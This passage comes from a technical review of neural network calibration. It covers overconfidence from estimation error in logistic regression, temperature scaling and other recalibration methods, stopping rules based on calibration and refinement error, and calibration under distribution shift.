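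The size of the gap between training and test accuracy does not determine how miscalibrated a network is. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet to 100% training accuracy with both SGD and SAM. Its test error was 25% with SGD and 15% with SAM, so the gap was less than twice as large with SGD, but its test ECE was four times as high. Temperature scaling can also change a network's test ECE greatly without changing the accuracy gap.

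The bound is an observed regularity and doesn't show that the generalization gap causes miscalibration. Carrell and colleagues think similar mechanisms probably produce both gaps. A theorem in *What You See is What You Get* (2022) shows how this could happen in binary classification. If a training method has strong distributional generalization, which means roughly that statistical tests of a model's behaviour have similar average results on training and test data, then the binned calibration error is similar on both. Checking whether each prediction is correct is also such a test, so the method has a small generalization gap too.

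Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, proved a limit on the calibration gap that does not involve the error rate. They consider $n$ pairs of examples, with a coin toss for each pair deciding which example goes into the training set and which into the test set. Let $I$ be the information that the difference between the two ECEs carries about the coin tosses. For two classes and $B$ bins,

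$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{8\,(I + B \log 2)}{n}}$$

With 20,000 pairs and 27 bins, the bound is 0.087 even if $I$ is zero. At the largest possible $I$, $n \log 2$, the bound is above 2 and therefore useless. In experiments with small image networks, Futami and Fujisawa obtained values below 1 when they chose a suitable number of bins. The bound supports the importance of data because it shrinks as $n$ grows if $I$ grows more slowly than $n$. It doesn't prove the claim of Carrell and colleagues, because it doesn't compare the calibration gap with the generalization gap.

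### When training ECE is not close to zero

Two results conflict with the claim by Carrell and colleagues that training ECE is low throughout training. One is the miscalibrated logistic regression of Błasiok and colleagues, but it is a much simpler model than a deep network. The other, from Morosini and colleagues, is a stronger challenge because it concerns neural networks. In all their cross-entropy experiments with the small two-hidden-layer network, training ECE started low, rose during training and later fell again. It rose as training approached the edge of stability, where the loss curves so sharply that gradient steps start to overshoot and the weights oscillate. This happened well before the network fitted its training images.

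The peak was about as high with SAM as with ordinary gradient descent, but much lower with Muon and with BulkSGD, a variant of SGD that removes the steepest directions from each update. Overshooting in steep directions may therefore temporarily disturb calibration on the training set. The experiment was small, so the peak may be lower in the settings that Carrell and colleagues studied. The decomposition holds regardless, but a small generalization gap in mid-training doesn't guarantee a small test ECE.

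### Near-certainty around the training points

When a network fits its training data, the less its confidence falls on new inputs, the more overconfident it is on test data. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) measured how confidence changes with distance from a training image, expressed as a fraction of the distance to the nearest training image of another class. Networks with zero training error gave the first image's class a probability close to 1 up to about 0.2 or 0.3 of that distance.

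The initial experiments used about a tenth of each dataset and trained for 500 epochs. On CIFAR-10, several networks already behaved this way after 50 epochs, and the results after 250 were nearly identical to those after 500. On full datasets, Chidambaram and Ge instead measured confidence within a fixed distance of each image, and the near-certainty largely persisted. It also largely persisted when the images had random labels, so it does not require real differences between the classes.

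The large differences between logits help explain why these regions extend so far. In ResNeXt-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 14.6 on the training images and the second largest 0.4. At those averages, confidence exceeds 0.99999, so the largest logit can fall by several units as the image changes before confidence drops noticeably. These results are averages, so they are compatible with the fragile margins that Morosini and colleagues found when an adversary chose the worst direction.

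However, many test images must lie outside these regions. An image less than a third of the way from a training image to the nearest image of another class is closer to that training image than to any image of another class. Inside the regions, the network therefore predicts the same class as a nearest-neighbor classifier. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbor classifier on raw pixels is far less accurate than a good network, so the two must disagree on many test images. The regions may help explain how confidence spreads beyond the training data, but they can't fully explain overconfidence on test data.

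Chidambaram and Ge repeated the measurement around test images. The average probability that the networks assigned to the true class was still between 0.9 and 1 for several combinations of network and dataset, but was lower for others. Chidambaram and Ge attribute the lower values to misclassified images, so these values don't show that the networks were less confident on test data.

Mixup trains a network on blended images, which limit its confidence between the training points, so it gives more direct evidence that behaviour there matters. Chidambaram and Ge compared mixup with ordinary training to zero training error, without other regularization, at different levels of label noise. The table gives the test ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs. SVHN is a collection of street photographs of house numbers.

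| Dataset | Label noise | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 23.2 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 36.4 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 56.4 | 17.6 |
| SVHN | 0% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| SVHN | 25% | 21.4 | 8.9 |
| SVHN | 50% | 48.8 | 13.1 |

Under ordinary training, ECE rose steeply with label noise, as the decomposition predicts for networks that fit every noisy training label but can't predict the noise in new labels. Mixup networks were also more accurate on CIFAR-10, which accounts for part of their advantage there. On SVHN they were less accurate than the ordinary networks at every noise level, but their ECE was far lower when the labels were noisy.

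## Overconfidence in small, correctly specified models

A classifier can be overconfident on new data without fitting every training label. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved this for logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. In their setting, two of the three classical conditions for calibration hold. The model family contains the true probabilities, and the training loss is convex, so the optimizer can find its minimum. The third fails because the training set is finite. The fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level, even when the training examples far outnumber the parameters.

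### The model and the theorem

Each input $x$ has $d$ features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A true weight vector $w_\star$ determines the labels, and label 1 has probability $\sigma(w_\star \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Logistic regression finds the vector $\hat{w}$ with the lowest average cross-entropy on $n$ examples and predicts $\sigma(\hat{w} \cdot x)$. Its calibration error at level $p$ is

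$$\Delta_p = p - P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \sigma(\hat{w} \cdot x) = p\bigr)$$

For $p$ above 0.5, a positive $\Delta_p$ means overconfidence. Predictions below 0.5 mirror those above it.

Bai and colleagues let $n$ and $d$ grow together, so that $d/n$ approaches a fixed number $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is small enough, $\Delta_p$ converges to a positive limit for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1. For small $\kappa$ this limit is approximately $C_p \kappa$, where $C_p$ depends on $p$ and the length of $w_\star$. Doubling the training set therefore roughly halves the overconfidence. The average error over all predictions, which is the ECE without binning, shrinks at the same rate. An earlier bound based on excess loss established only that this average is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and did not determine whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

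### Errors in length and direction

The calibration error has a closed form for any fitted vector. Suppose the model predicts $p$ for some input, so that $\hat{w} \cdot x = \sigma^{-1}(p)$. Because the features are normally distributed, the true logit $w_\star \cdot x$ of such inputs is also normally distributed, with a mean and a spread that depend on the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors. Averaging the true probability over this distribution gives

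$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat{w}\|} \cos\theta \; \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\| \sin\theta \; Z\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

If $\hat{w}$ points in the right direction but is too long, every predicted logit is too large by the same factor. An error in direction causes overconfidence even if the length is right. Part of each predicted logit then comes from estimation error, so the true logit is on average only $\cos\theta$ times the predicted one. The true logit also varies among inputs that receive the same prediction. Since the logistic function flattens at high logits, this variation lowers the average true probability further.

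Both errors come from estimating many weights at once. The error in each weight has variance proportional to $1/n$, so the sum of the squared errors over $d$ weights is proportional to $d/n$. Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to $w_\star$, so it turns the fitted vector away from the true one and makes it longer.

The fit also exaggerates the component along $w_\star$. Bai and colleagues use the equations from *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018). In that paper, with 4,000 examples, 800 features and a fairly strong signal, the fitted weights were about 1.5 times the true ones on average. That is five examples per feature, and textbooks often treat five or ten as enough for the weights to be nearly unbiased.

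### A simulation with 2,000 samples and 100 parameters

Bai and colleagues simulated the model with $n = 2{,}000$, $d = 100$ and a true weight vector of length 1. For these values, the equations give a fitted vector about 18% too long, at an angle of about 27 degrees to the true one. Its component along $w_\star$ is only about 6% too long, and most of the extra length comes from the perpendicular error. The table shows the resulting true frequencies, and what they would be if only the length or only the direction were wrong.

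| Predicted probability | True frequency | Only the length wrong | Only the direction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The fitted model's average confidence is about 70%, but its accuracy is about 65%. The true model's accuracy and average confidence would both be about 67%. Estimation error therefore raises confidence and lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

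This overconfidence appears only on new data, as in the networks that Carrell and colleagues studied. On the training data, rescaling the logits of $\hat{w}$ can't lower the loss.

The simulation also varied $n$ from 400 to 10,000 with the same 100 parameters. Bai and colleagues did not need a test set because the closed form gives the exact calibration error of each fitted vector. The model was overconfident at every sample size, and more so at smaller ones. The curves averaged over five runs were almost identical to the theoretical ones, although the theory describes the limit of infinitely many features.

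### Why classical theory predicts no direction

In the classical statistical limit, $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, and $\sqrt{n}\,\Delta_p$ approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. The model is therefore about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident.

The two theories are compatible because the calibration error has a random part of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a systematic part of order $d/n$. When $d$ is fixed, the systematic part shrinks faster than the random part, so it vanishes in the limit even after multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$. When $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, the systematic part stays constant while the random part shrinks to zero.

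Which theory better describes a real dataset depends roughly on how $d$ compares with $\sqrt{n}$. With 2,000 examples and 5 parameters, the systematic error at a prediction of 0.8 is about 0.4 percentage points, but the error varies by about 1.3 points between training sets, so whether the model is overconfident or underconfident is largely a matter of chance. With 100 parameters, the systematic error is about 7 points and the variation only about 1 point, so practically every training set produces an overconfident model.

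### An activation function that causes underconfidence

Bai and colleagues also replaced the logistic function with other activation functions, meaning other increasing curves that turn a score into a probability. The labels follow the chosen curve, and training uses the loss that matches it, so the model is still correct. With $t = \sigma^{-1}(p)$, the constant in the $d/n$ rate is

$$C_p = A\, t\, \sigma'(t) - \tfrac{1}{2} B\, \sigma''(t)$$

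where $A$ and $B$ are positive numbers that depend on the activation function and the length of $w_\star$. For the logistic function and a true vector of length 1, $A$ is about 5.9 and $B$ about 4.8, so $C_{0.8}$ is about 1.5. At $d/n = 0.01$, a prediction of 0.8 is therefore too high by about 1.5 percentage points.

The first term is positive for every $p$ above 0.5. The sign of the second depends on the curvature of $\sigma$. Where $\sigma$ flattens out, as the logistic function does at all positive scores, $\sigma''$ is negative and both terms produce overconfidence. Where $\sigma$ steepens, variation in the true logit raises the average true probability instead of lowering it, and the model is underconfident if this effect is strong enough.

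To get such a case, Bai and colleagues constructed the function

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi$$

which equals 0 below this range and 1 above it. It is almost flat near zero and then steepens. In simulations, the fitted model was underconfident for predictions between 0.50 and about 0.51. (The proof requires a slightly smoothed version of the function.) Underconfidence at every level is impossible, because a curve that can't exceed 1 has to flatten out somewhere. The example shows that a correct model and a proper loss don't always produce overconfidence, but the effect is weak, and ordinary classifiers use the logistic function or the softmax.

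### Photographs with real and artificial labels

The theorem assumes two classes and normally distributed inputs. To test its conclusion outside these assumptions, Bai and colleagues trained a softmax version of logistic regression on the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 pixel values per image. The model was overconfident on the 5,000 test images, especially at high confidence. Its training loss stayed well above zero, so it had not memorized the images.

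A linear model is wrong for photographs, and a wrong model family can cause miscalibration by itself. Bai and colleagues ruled this out by sampling new labels from the fitted model's probabilities, which makes a linear softmax model exactly right for these labels. A second model trained on them was even more overconfident than the first, so estimation error is enough to cause overconfidence on realistic inputs. Both results also held with all ten classes.

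The theorem covers cases with more training data per weight than this experiment used. The model has five weights per pixel value, or 15,360 in total, so there were fewer than two training images per weight.

### The same effect in medical statistics

Medical statisticians have long known that logistic models fitted to small samples make predictions that are too extreme. To measure this, they multiply a model's logits by one number and add another, choosing both to best fit the outcomes of new patients. The multiplier is called the calibration slope, and a value below 1 indicates overconfidence. In the simulation with 100 parameters, the slope is about 0.72.

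Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, tested a formula for the sample size needed to reach a chosen average slope. This sample size is proportional to the number of parameters, consistent with the $d/n$ rate. For a model with 12 predictors, moderate predictive strength and an event that affects half of the patients, a slope of 0.9 requires 520 patients according to the formula. The formula worked reasonably well for weak and moderate models, but the most predictive models needed at least twice the calculated number of patients.

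Researchers without new patients often estimate the slope by bootstrapping, or refitting the model on samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the original patients, so each refit has more parameters per distinct patient than the original fit. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, proved that a standard bootstrap correction can therefore remain biased no matter how many resamples it uses. When the predictors carry little information, the correction overestimates the slope, so a model rescaled by that estimate is still overconfident.

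### Penalized and multiclass models

The theorem covers only models without a penalty, but Bai and colleagues expect a squared-weight penalty to improve calibration as long as it shortens the fitted vector without turning it much further from the true one. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed models with this penalty in the same limit and found that overconfidence turned into underconfidence as the penalty grew. In most of their settings, the penalty with the lowest held-out loss gave much less overconfidence than the penalty with the lowest held-out error rate. With plentiful data and noisy labels, the penalty with the lowest error rate gave less overconfidence.

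The labels followed a curve slightly different from the logistic function, so the calibration error of the unpenalized model levelled off at about 0.0011 instead of falling to zero. The $d/n$ rate should therefore eventually stop holding on real data, where the model is never exactly right.

Choosing a penalty that predicts well does not guarantee good calibration. In simulations with small samples, *Think before you shrink* (2023) found that logistic regression with a cross-validated squared-weight penalty predicted well but had calibration slopes far below 1. Firth's method, which corrects the bias of the fitted weights, gave better calibration.

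In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) turned the closed form into a correction for any convex loss and penalty. They estimate the angle between the fitted and true vectors from the training data, then average the predicted probability over noise that grows with the angle. The corrected model is calibrated in the limit, and no other function of its logits gives a lower expected loss. Their method assumes that the activation function, the length of the true vector and the correlations between features are known.

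There is less exact theory for models with more than two classes. *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model* (2022) extends the medical sample-size criteria to multinomial logistic regression, again to keep the necessary shrinkage to 10% or less.

### How far the result carries to deep networks

Bai and colleagues show that a model doesn't need more parameters than training examples to be overconfident. In their plots, a simulated logistic regression and a wide 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet are both overconfident across confidence levels. But the two could be overconfident for different reasons, and we can't determine from the theorem how much of the ResNet's overconfidence comes from estimation error.

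The $d/n$ formula stops applying once the model can separate the training data and its logits can grow without limit. Clarté and colleagues found this transition at about 2.4 examples per parameter in one noisy setting. Most of the overconfident networks of 2017 were well past such a transition, so logit growth probably also contributed to their overconfidence.

More training data should reduce overconfidence under either explanation, so the good calibration of networks trained on a constant supply of fresh images can't show which explanation matters more.

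Using a network's parameter count as $d$ in the $d/n$ rate would also be misleading. In logistic regression, each input feature has one weight, so the number of parameters equals the input dimension. Clarté and colleagues studied a model with fixed random hidden weights, which let them vary the number of parameters while keeping the input dimension and the number of examples constant. Without regularization, calibration was worst when the model had just enough parameters to separate the training data. Adding parameters beyond that point improved calibration, whereas the $d/n$ rate would have predicted that it would get worse.

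## Temperature scaling and the choice of when to stop training

Logit growth and estimation error both make a network's logits too large. If all the logits are too large by about the same factor, dividing them by that factor should restore calibration. Temperature scaling does this, and it removed most of the measured miscalibration of the 2017 networks. Since the correction takes little computation, a network's calibration before rescaling is a poor guide for deciding when to stop training and which training methods to use.

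### How to fit the temperature

In the procedure of Guo and colleagues, developers first freeze the trained network and compute its logits on held-out examples. These can be the examples they already used to tune the training settings. They then search for the temperature $T > 0$ that gives the rescaled probabilities

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

the lowest average cross-entropy on those examples. From then on, they divide every logit by $T$ before applying the softmax.

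With $T = 2$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the accuracy doesn't change.

The search is easy because the loss is convex in $\beta = 1/T$. Its derivative, summed over the held-out examples $i$, is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \sum_i \Bigl( \sum_k q_{ik} z_{ik} - z_{i y_i} \Bigr)$$

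The inner sum is the average logit under the rescaled probabilities, and $z_{i y_i}$ is the logit of the true class. If the total is positive, the probabilities are too extreme and $T$ should be higher. Berta and colleagues find the zero by repeatedly halving an interval, and 30 halvings are enough. Guo and colleagues use a standard optimizer, which takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

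At the best temperature, the average entropy of the predicted probabilities equals the average loss on the held-out labels. The entropy is the expected loss if the labels followed those probabilities. An overconfident network has a higher average loss than average entropy, and temperature scaling removes the difference.

### Results on the 2017 networks

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. Histogram binning replaces all probabilities in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin on held-out data, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The table gives the ECE on test data in per cent.

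| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 110 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 25.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 32 | 15.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 24.4 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | – | 4.4 | 4.8 |
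| Bird species, ResNet 50 | 9.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 21.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Newsgroup articles, 3 layers | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments and was at most about 0.6 percentage points behind the best method in the other five. It had no such advantage on text, where histogram binning did better on the newsgroup articles. On the Reuters articles, the ECE was already below 1%, and temperature scaling raised it very slightly.

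The binning methods can also reduce accuracy, which the ECE doesn't measure. They correct each class separately, which can change the predicted class. Histogram binning raised the ImageNet network's error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%.

The cross-entropy results agree with the ECE. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which fits one parameter, lowered the test loss from 1.50 to 1.04, and vector scaling, which fits 200, lowered it to 1.05. Kumar and colleagues found that measuring ECE with 15 bins can miss half or more of the remaining error, so the ECE figures after scaling may be too low.

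### What the success of a single number reveals

Vector scaling could have corrected some classes more than others, but the multipliers it learned for each class were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". In these networks, most of the error did come from logits that were too large by about the same factor in every class.

The failure of matrix scaling is weaker evidence for this. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 images, so it overfitted badly. More complicated patterns of miscalibration could exist that such a small sample can't reveal. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, says the field relies on simple functions because held-out sets are usually much smaller than training sets.

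Berta and colleagues describe a case in which one temperature is exactly enough. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each follow a normal distribution, with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear model with any weights $w$ produces the logit $z = w \cdot x$. This logit is also normally distributed within each class, with means $m$ and $-m$ and a shared variance $v$. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds given $z$ are

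$$\frac{(z + m)^2 - (z - m)^2}{2v} = \frac{2m}{v}\, z$$

The true log-odds are therefore a constant multiple of the model's logit, and $T = v/(2m)$ makes the model perfectly calibrated (assuming $m$ is positive, meaning the model does better than chance). For example, if $m = 4$ and $v = 16$, every logit is twice as large as it should be.

This holds whether $w$ is too long or points in the wrong direction. A wrong direction makes the model less accurate, which no temperature can repair, but its effect on calibration is still a common factor, which a temperature can correct. The success of temperature scaling therefore doesn't show whether miscalibration comes from logit growth after the training data are fitted or from the estimation error that Bai and colleagues analysed. Guo and colleagues observed on CIFAR-100 that the best temperature rises during training, which is better evidence for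 logit growth.

### What one temperature can't correct

A single temperature can't fix errors that differ between classes. If a network is overconfident when it predicts "cat" and underconfident when it predicts "dog", any change in temperature that helps one makes the other worse. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, offers vector scaling for such cases.

Errors can also differ between inputs of the same class. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) object that a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike. This is compatible with good calibration, since a fifth of all predictions with confidence 0.8 should be wrong. But a single temperature ignores any clues in the network's internal features about which predictions are likely to be wrong.

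Joy and colleagues therefore train a small second network to choose a temperature for each input, based on how typical the input's features are of each class. They train it on held-out data, because the classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, and the best temperature for a correct prediction is close to zero. They report a lower ECE than with a single temperature on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy stays the same too, since all the logits for an input are divided by the same positive number.

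Overlapping classes are a more fundamental problem for temperature scaling. Chidambaram and Ge proved that for networks that fit every training label and stay confident near the training points, temperature scaling works less well the more the classes overlap. A modified form of mixup, which changes the training itself, does not degrade in this way. Chidambaram and Ge saw the same effect in an experiment when they moved two high-dimensional normal distributions closer together.

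This is consistent with the result of Berta and colleagues, which also concerns normally distributed classes but uses a linear model. A linear model's logits are close to zero near its boundary, where the classes overlap most. A network that fits every label can have large logits there too, in which case no single temperature suits both these inputs and the clear-cut ones.

Disagreement among annotators also causes difficulty. Suppose 60% of annotators find a comment offensive, but the dataset records only the majority's verdict. A temperature fitted to such labels calibrates the network's predicted probability that the majority finds the comment offensive, which can be far from the 60% of annotators who do.

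On subjective language tasks, temperature scaling may greatly reduce ECE but leave most of the loss. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports an experiment on such tasks with a model trained on soft labels, which give a probability to each answer instead of choosing one. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 59%, from 0.193 to 0.079, but the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, fell by less than 5%, from 0.826 to 0.788. Most of the remaining score is probably refinement error, part of which comes from disagreement among annotators.

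### Calibration and refinement reach their minima at different times

Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error but can't change refinement error, because anyone who knows the temperature can undo the division of the logits and recover the original probabilities. To track the two errors during training, Berta and colleagues fitted a temperature on the validation set after each epoch and took the remaining validation loss as the refinement error.

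In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, calibration error reached its minimum while refinement error was still falling. The network was trained without weight decay to make the effect more visible. Logit growth explains this order, because it can make a network overconfident while the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart.

Developers often keep the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Since this loss is the sum of the two errors, that epoch is a compromise between them and minimizes neither. In the 2017 training curves on CIFAR-100, test error fell further after the loss reached its minimum, so stopping at the minimum would have left the network with a higher test error.

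Berta and colleagues propose keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and using it with its fitted temperature. They fit the temperature and measure the loss on the same validation examples. This could overfit, but cross-validation worked no better in their tests, perhaps because temperature scaling has only one parameter. They credit Ranjan and colleagues with observing in 2024 that choosing the epoch by its loss after such corrections improves performance.

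They tested the rule on two networks and three image datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. All figures in the table are test results after temperature scaling, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

| Network and dataset | Loss, usual rule | Loss, new rule | Accuracy, usual rule | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
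| ResNet 18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet 18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The gains are small, with the loss falling by at most about 4%. They are clearest on CIFAR-100, where the ECE also fell from about 2% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, stopping at the lowest Brier score worked about as well. For an overconfident network, temperature scaling matters much more than the stopping rule. In the 2017 experiments, it reduced the ResNet's loss on CIFAR-100 by about 30%.

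Berta and colleagues also tested the rule on 196 tabular datasets, using boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. It helped on most of the larger datasets, but the results were noisy on those with fewer than about 10,000 examples, where fewer than 1,600 were left for validation.

Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty, where weakening the penalty has a similar effect to training for longer. Calibration error reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, as seems to be the case for images. Refinement error usually reached its minimum first when only a few features were informative. They predicted that treating the two errors separately would reduce the loss by about 2% in one typical case and by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

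### Training methods that make recalibration harder

Developers who plan to rescale the logits should compare training methods by their results after rescaling. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, did this for three methods that discourage confident predictions. The first, label smoothing, lowers the training target for the true class, for example from 1 to 0.955, and divides the rest among the other classes. The second penalizes the absolute size of the logits, and the third is focal loss. The table gives the ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling, for a 32-layer ResNet on the image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on the newsgroup articles.

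| Training method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 3.0 → 0.7 | 6.4 → 1.0 | 19.5 → 1.4 | 20.8 → 3.1 |
| Label smoothing | 1.8 → 1.4 | 2.7 → 2.5 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 5.9 → 5.2 |
| Logit penalty | 1.9 → 1.2 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 8.1 → 3.9 | 13.3 → 2.7 |
| Focal loss | 1.0 → 0.8 | 3.0 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 2.1 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

Before rescaling, plain cross-entropy had the worst calibration on every dataset, though the comparison favored the other methods because Wang and colleagues chose their strength by ECE on the test data. After rescaling, cross-entropy was the best or practically tied for the best on all three image datasets. The best temperatures for the other methods were mostly close to 1, so they had little overall overconfidence left for rescaling to remove. On CIFAR-10, the reliability diagrams for these methods still showed overconfidence among the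 less certain predictions. The methods had brought average confidence close to accuracy without calibrating each confidence level.

Wang and colleagues suggest that these methods erase information about how hard each example is. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. Harder images reach this point later. The largest logits covered a wide range under plain cross-entropy, but label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed them into a narrow one, where images learned early were hard to tell apart from those learned late.

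They then tested the opposite approach, a loss that gives extra weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. This loss made the networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling their ECE was lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though not on SVHN.

Weight decay can have a similar side effect. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100 with different strengths of weight decay. More weight decay lowered the ECE up to a point, as Guo and colleagues had found. But the ECE after temperature scaling rose steadily with weight decay, although it was almost always below the ECE before scaling.

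Developers may still have reason to use weight decay, because it can improve a network even while making it harder to recalibrate. In a broader comparison with two networks, Wang and Zhang made weight decay five times as strong. On CIFAR-100, the first network's ECE after scaling rose from 2.6% to 4.6%, but its accuracy also rose, from 73.8% to 77.3%, and its cross-entropy after scaling fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so this fall means that the network's refinement error decreased by more than its remaining calibration error increased. The same happened on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN and the reduced ImageNet the loss and the accuracy both got worse.

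The comparison also limits the earlier conclusion about focal loss. On CIFAR-100, both networks had an ECE of about 1.2% after scaling when trained with focal loss and more than 2.6% with standard training. Whether a method makes recalibration harder therefore depends on the dataset and training setup.

To locate the problem within the network, Wang and Zhang trained linear classifiers on the outputs of successive layers and rescaled each one. The ECE fell through the early layers but rose sharply in the last few, which added little accuracy. They attribute the rise to over-compression, meaning that the last layers discard too much information about the input.

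As a test, they froze the network's layers one group at a time during training, starting with the last layers. With the stronger weight decay on CIFAR-100, this cut the first network's ECE after scaling from 4.6% to 0.9% and its loss from 0.92 to 0.86, but also lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

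## Calibration under distribution shift

In the experiments so far, the test data came from the same source as the training data. In practice the data often change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera lens gets dirty. Networks that are well calibrated on their original test data usually become overconfident on the changed data, and a temperature fitted on the original data removes only part of the calibration error.

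### Why calibration does not carry over

The expected loss is an average over the training distribution, so a network's predictions on inputs that never occur in that distribution don't affect it. Two networks can agree on every input that does occur, and so have the same expected loss, but make opposite predictions on all other inputs. The architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer determine what a network outputs on those other inputs.

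An ordinary network can still produce large logits on inputs unlike its training data because it computes them from learned features, without measuring how closely an input resembles that data. If the boats in the training photographs were always on water, a car parked beside a harbour may get a high logit for "boat". The prediction is wrong, but its confidence can be as high as for a real boat.

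Calibration can also fail on inputs that were common in training. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every photograph, and is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones. If both kinds are equally common, it is perfectly calibrated. If a dirty lens then blurs every photograph, accuracy falls to 65% while confidence stays at 0.8. A classifier that gave the true probability for each photograph would remain calibrated, but ordinary calibration only requires confidence to match the average accuracy over all photographs given the same confidence.

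The standard for a good prediction depends on whether the input still belongs to a known class. A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, so accuracy and ECE keep their usual meaning. But if an animal classifier receives a photograph of a house number, every possible prediction is wrong, so its confidence should be low, ideally close to $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

### Corrupted images

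*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to test classifiers on damaged images of known classes. It applies noise, blur and other kinds of damage, each at five levels of intensity, to ImageNet photographs. Studies differ in how many kinds they include, up to the 19 in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), so their averages are not directly comparable. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the objection that such benchmarks often underestimate robustness because they don't let a model adapt to a corruption that occurs repeatedly.

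Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, or 80 combinations, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, and compared the uncorrected networks with several alternatives:

- Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on undamaged validation images.
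- Dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results of 128 passes.
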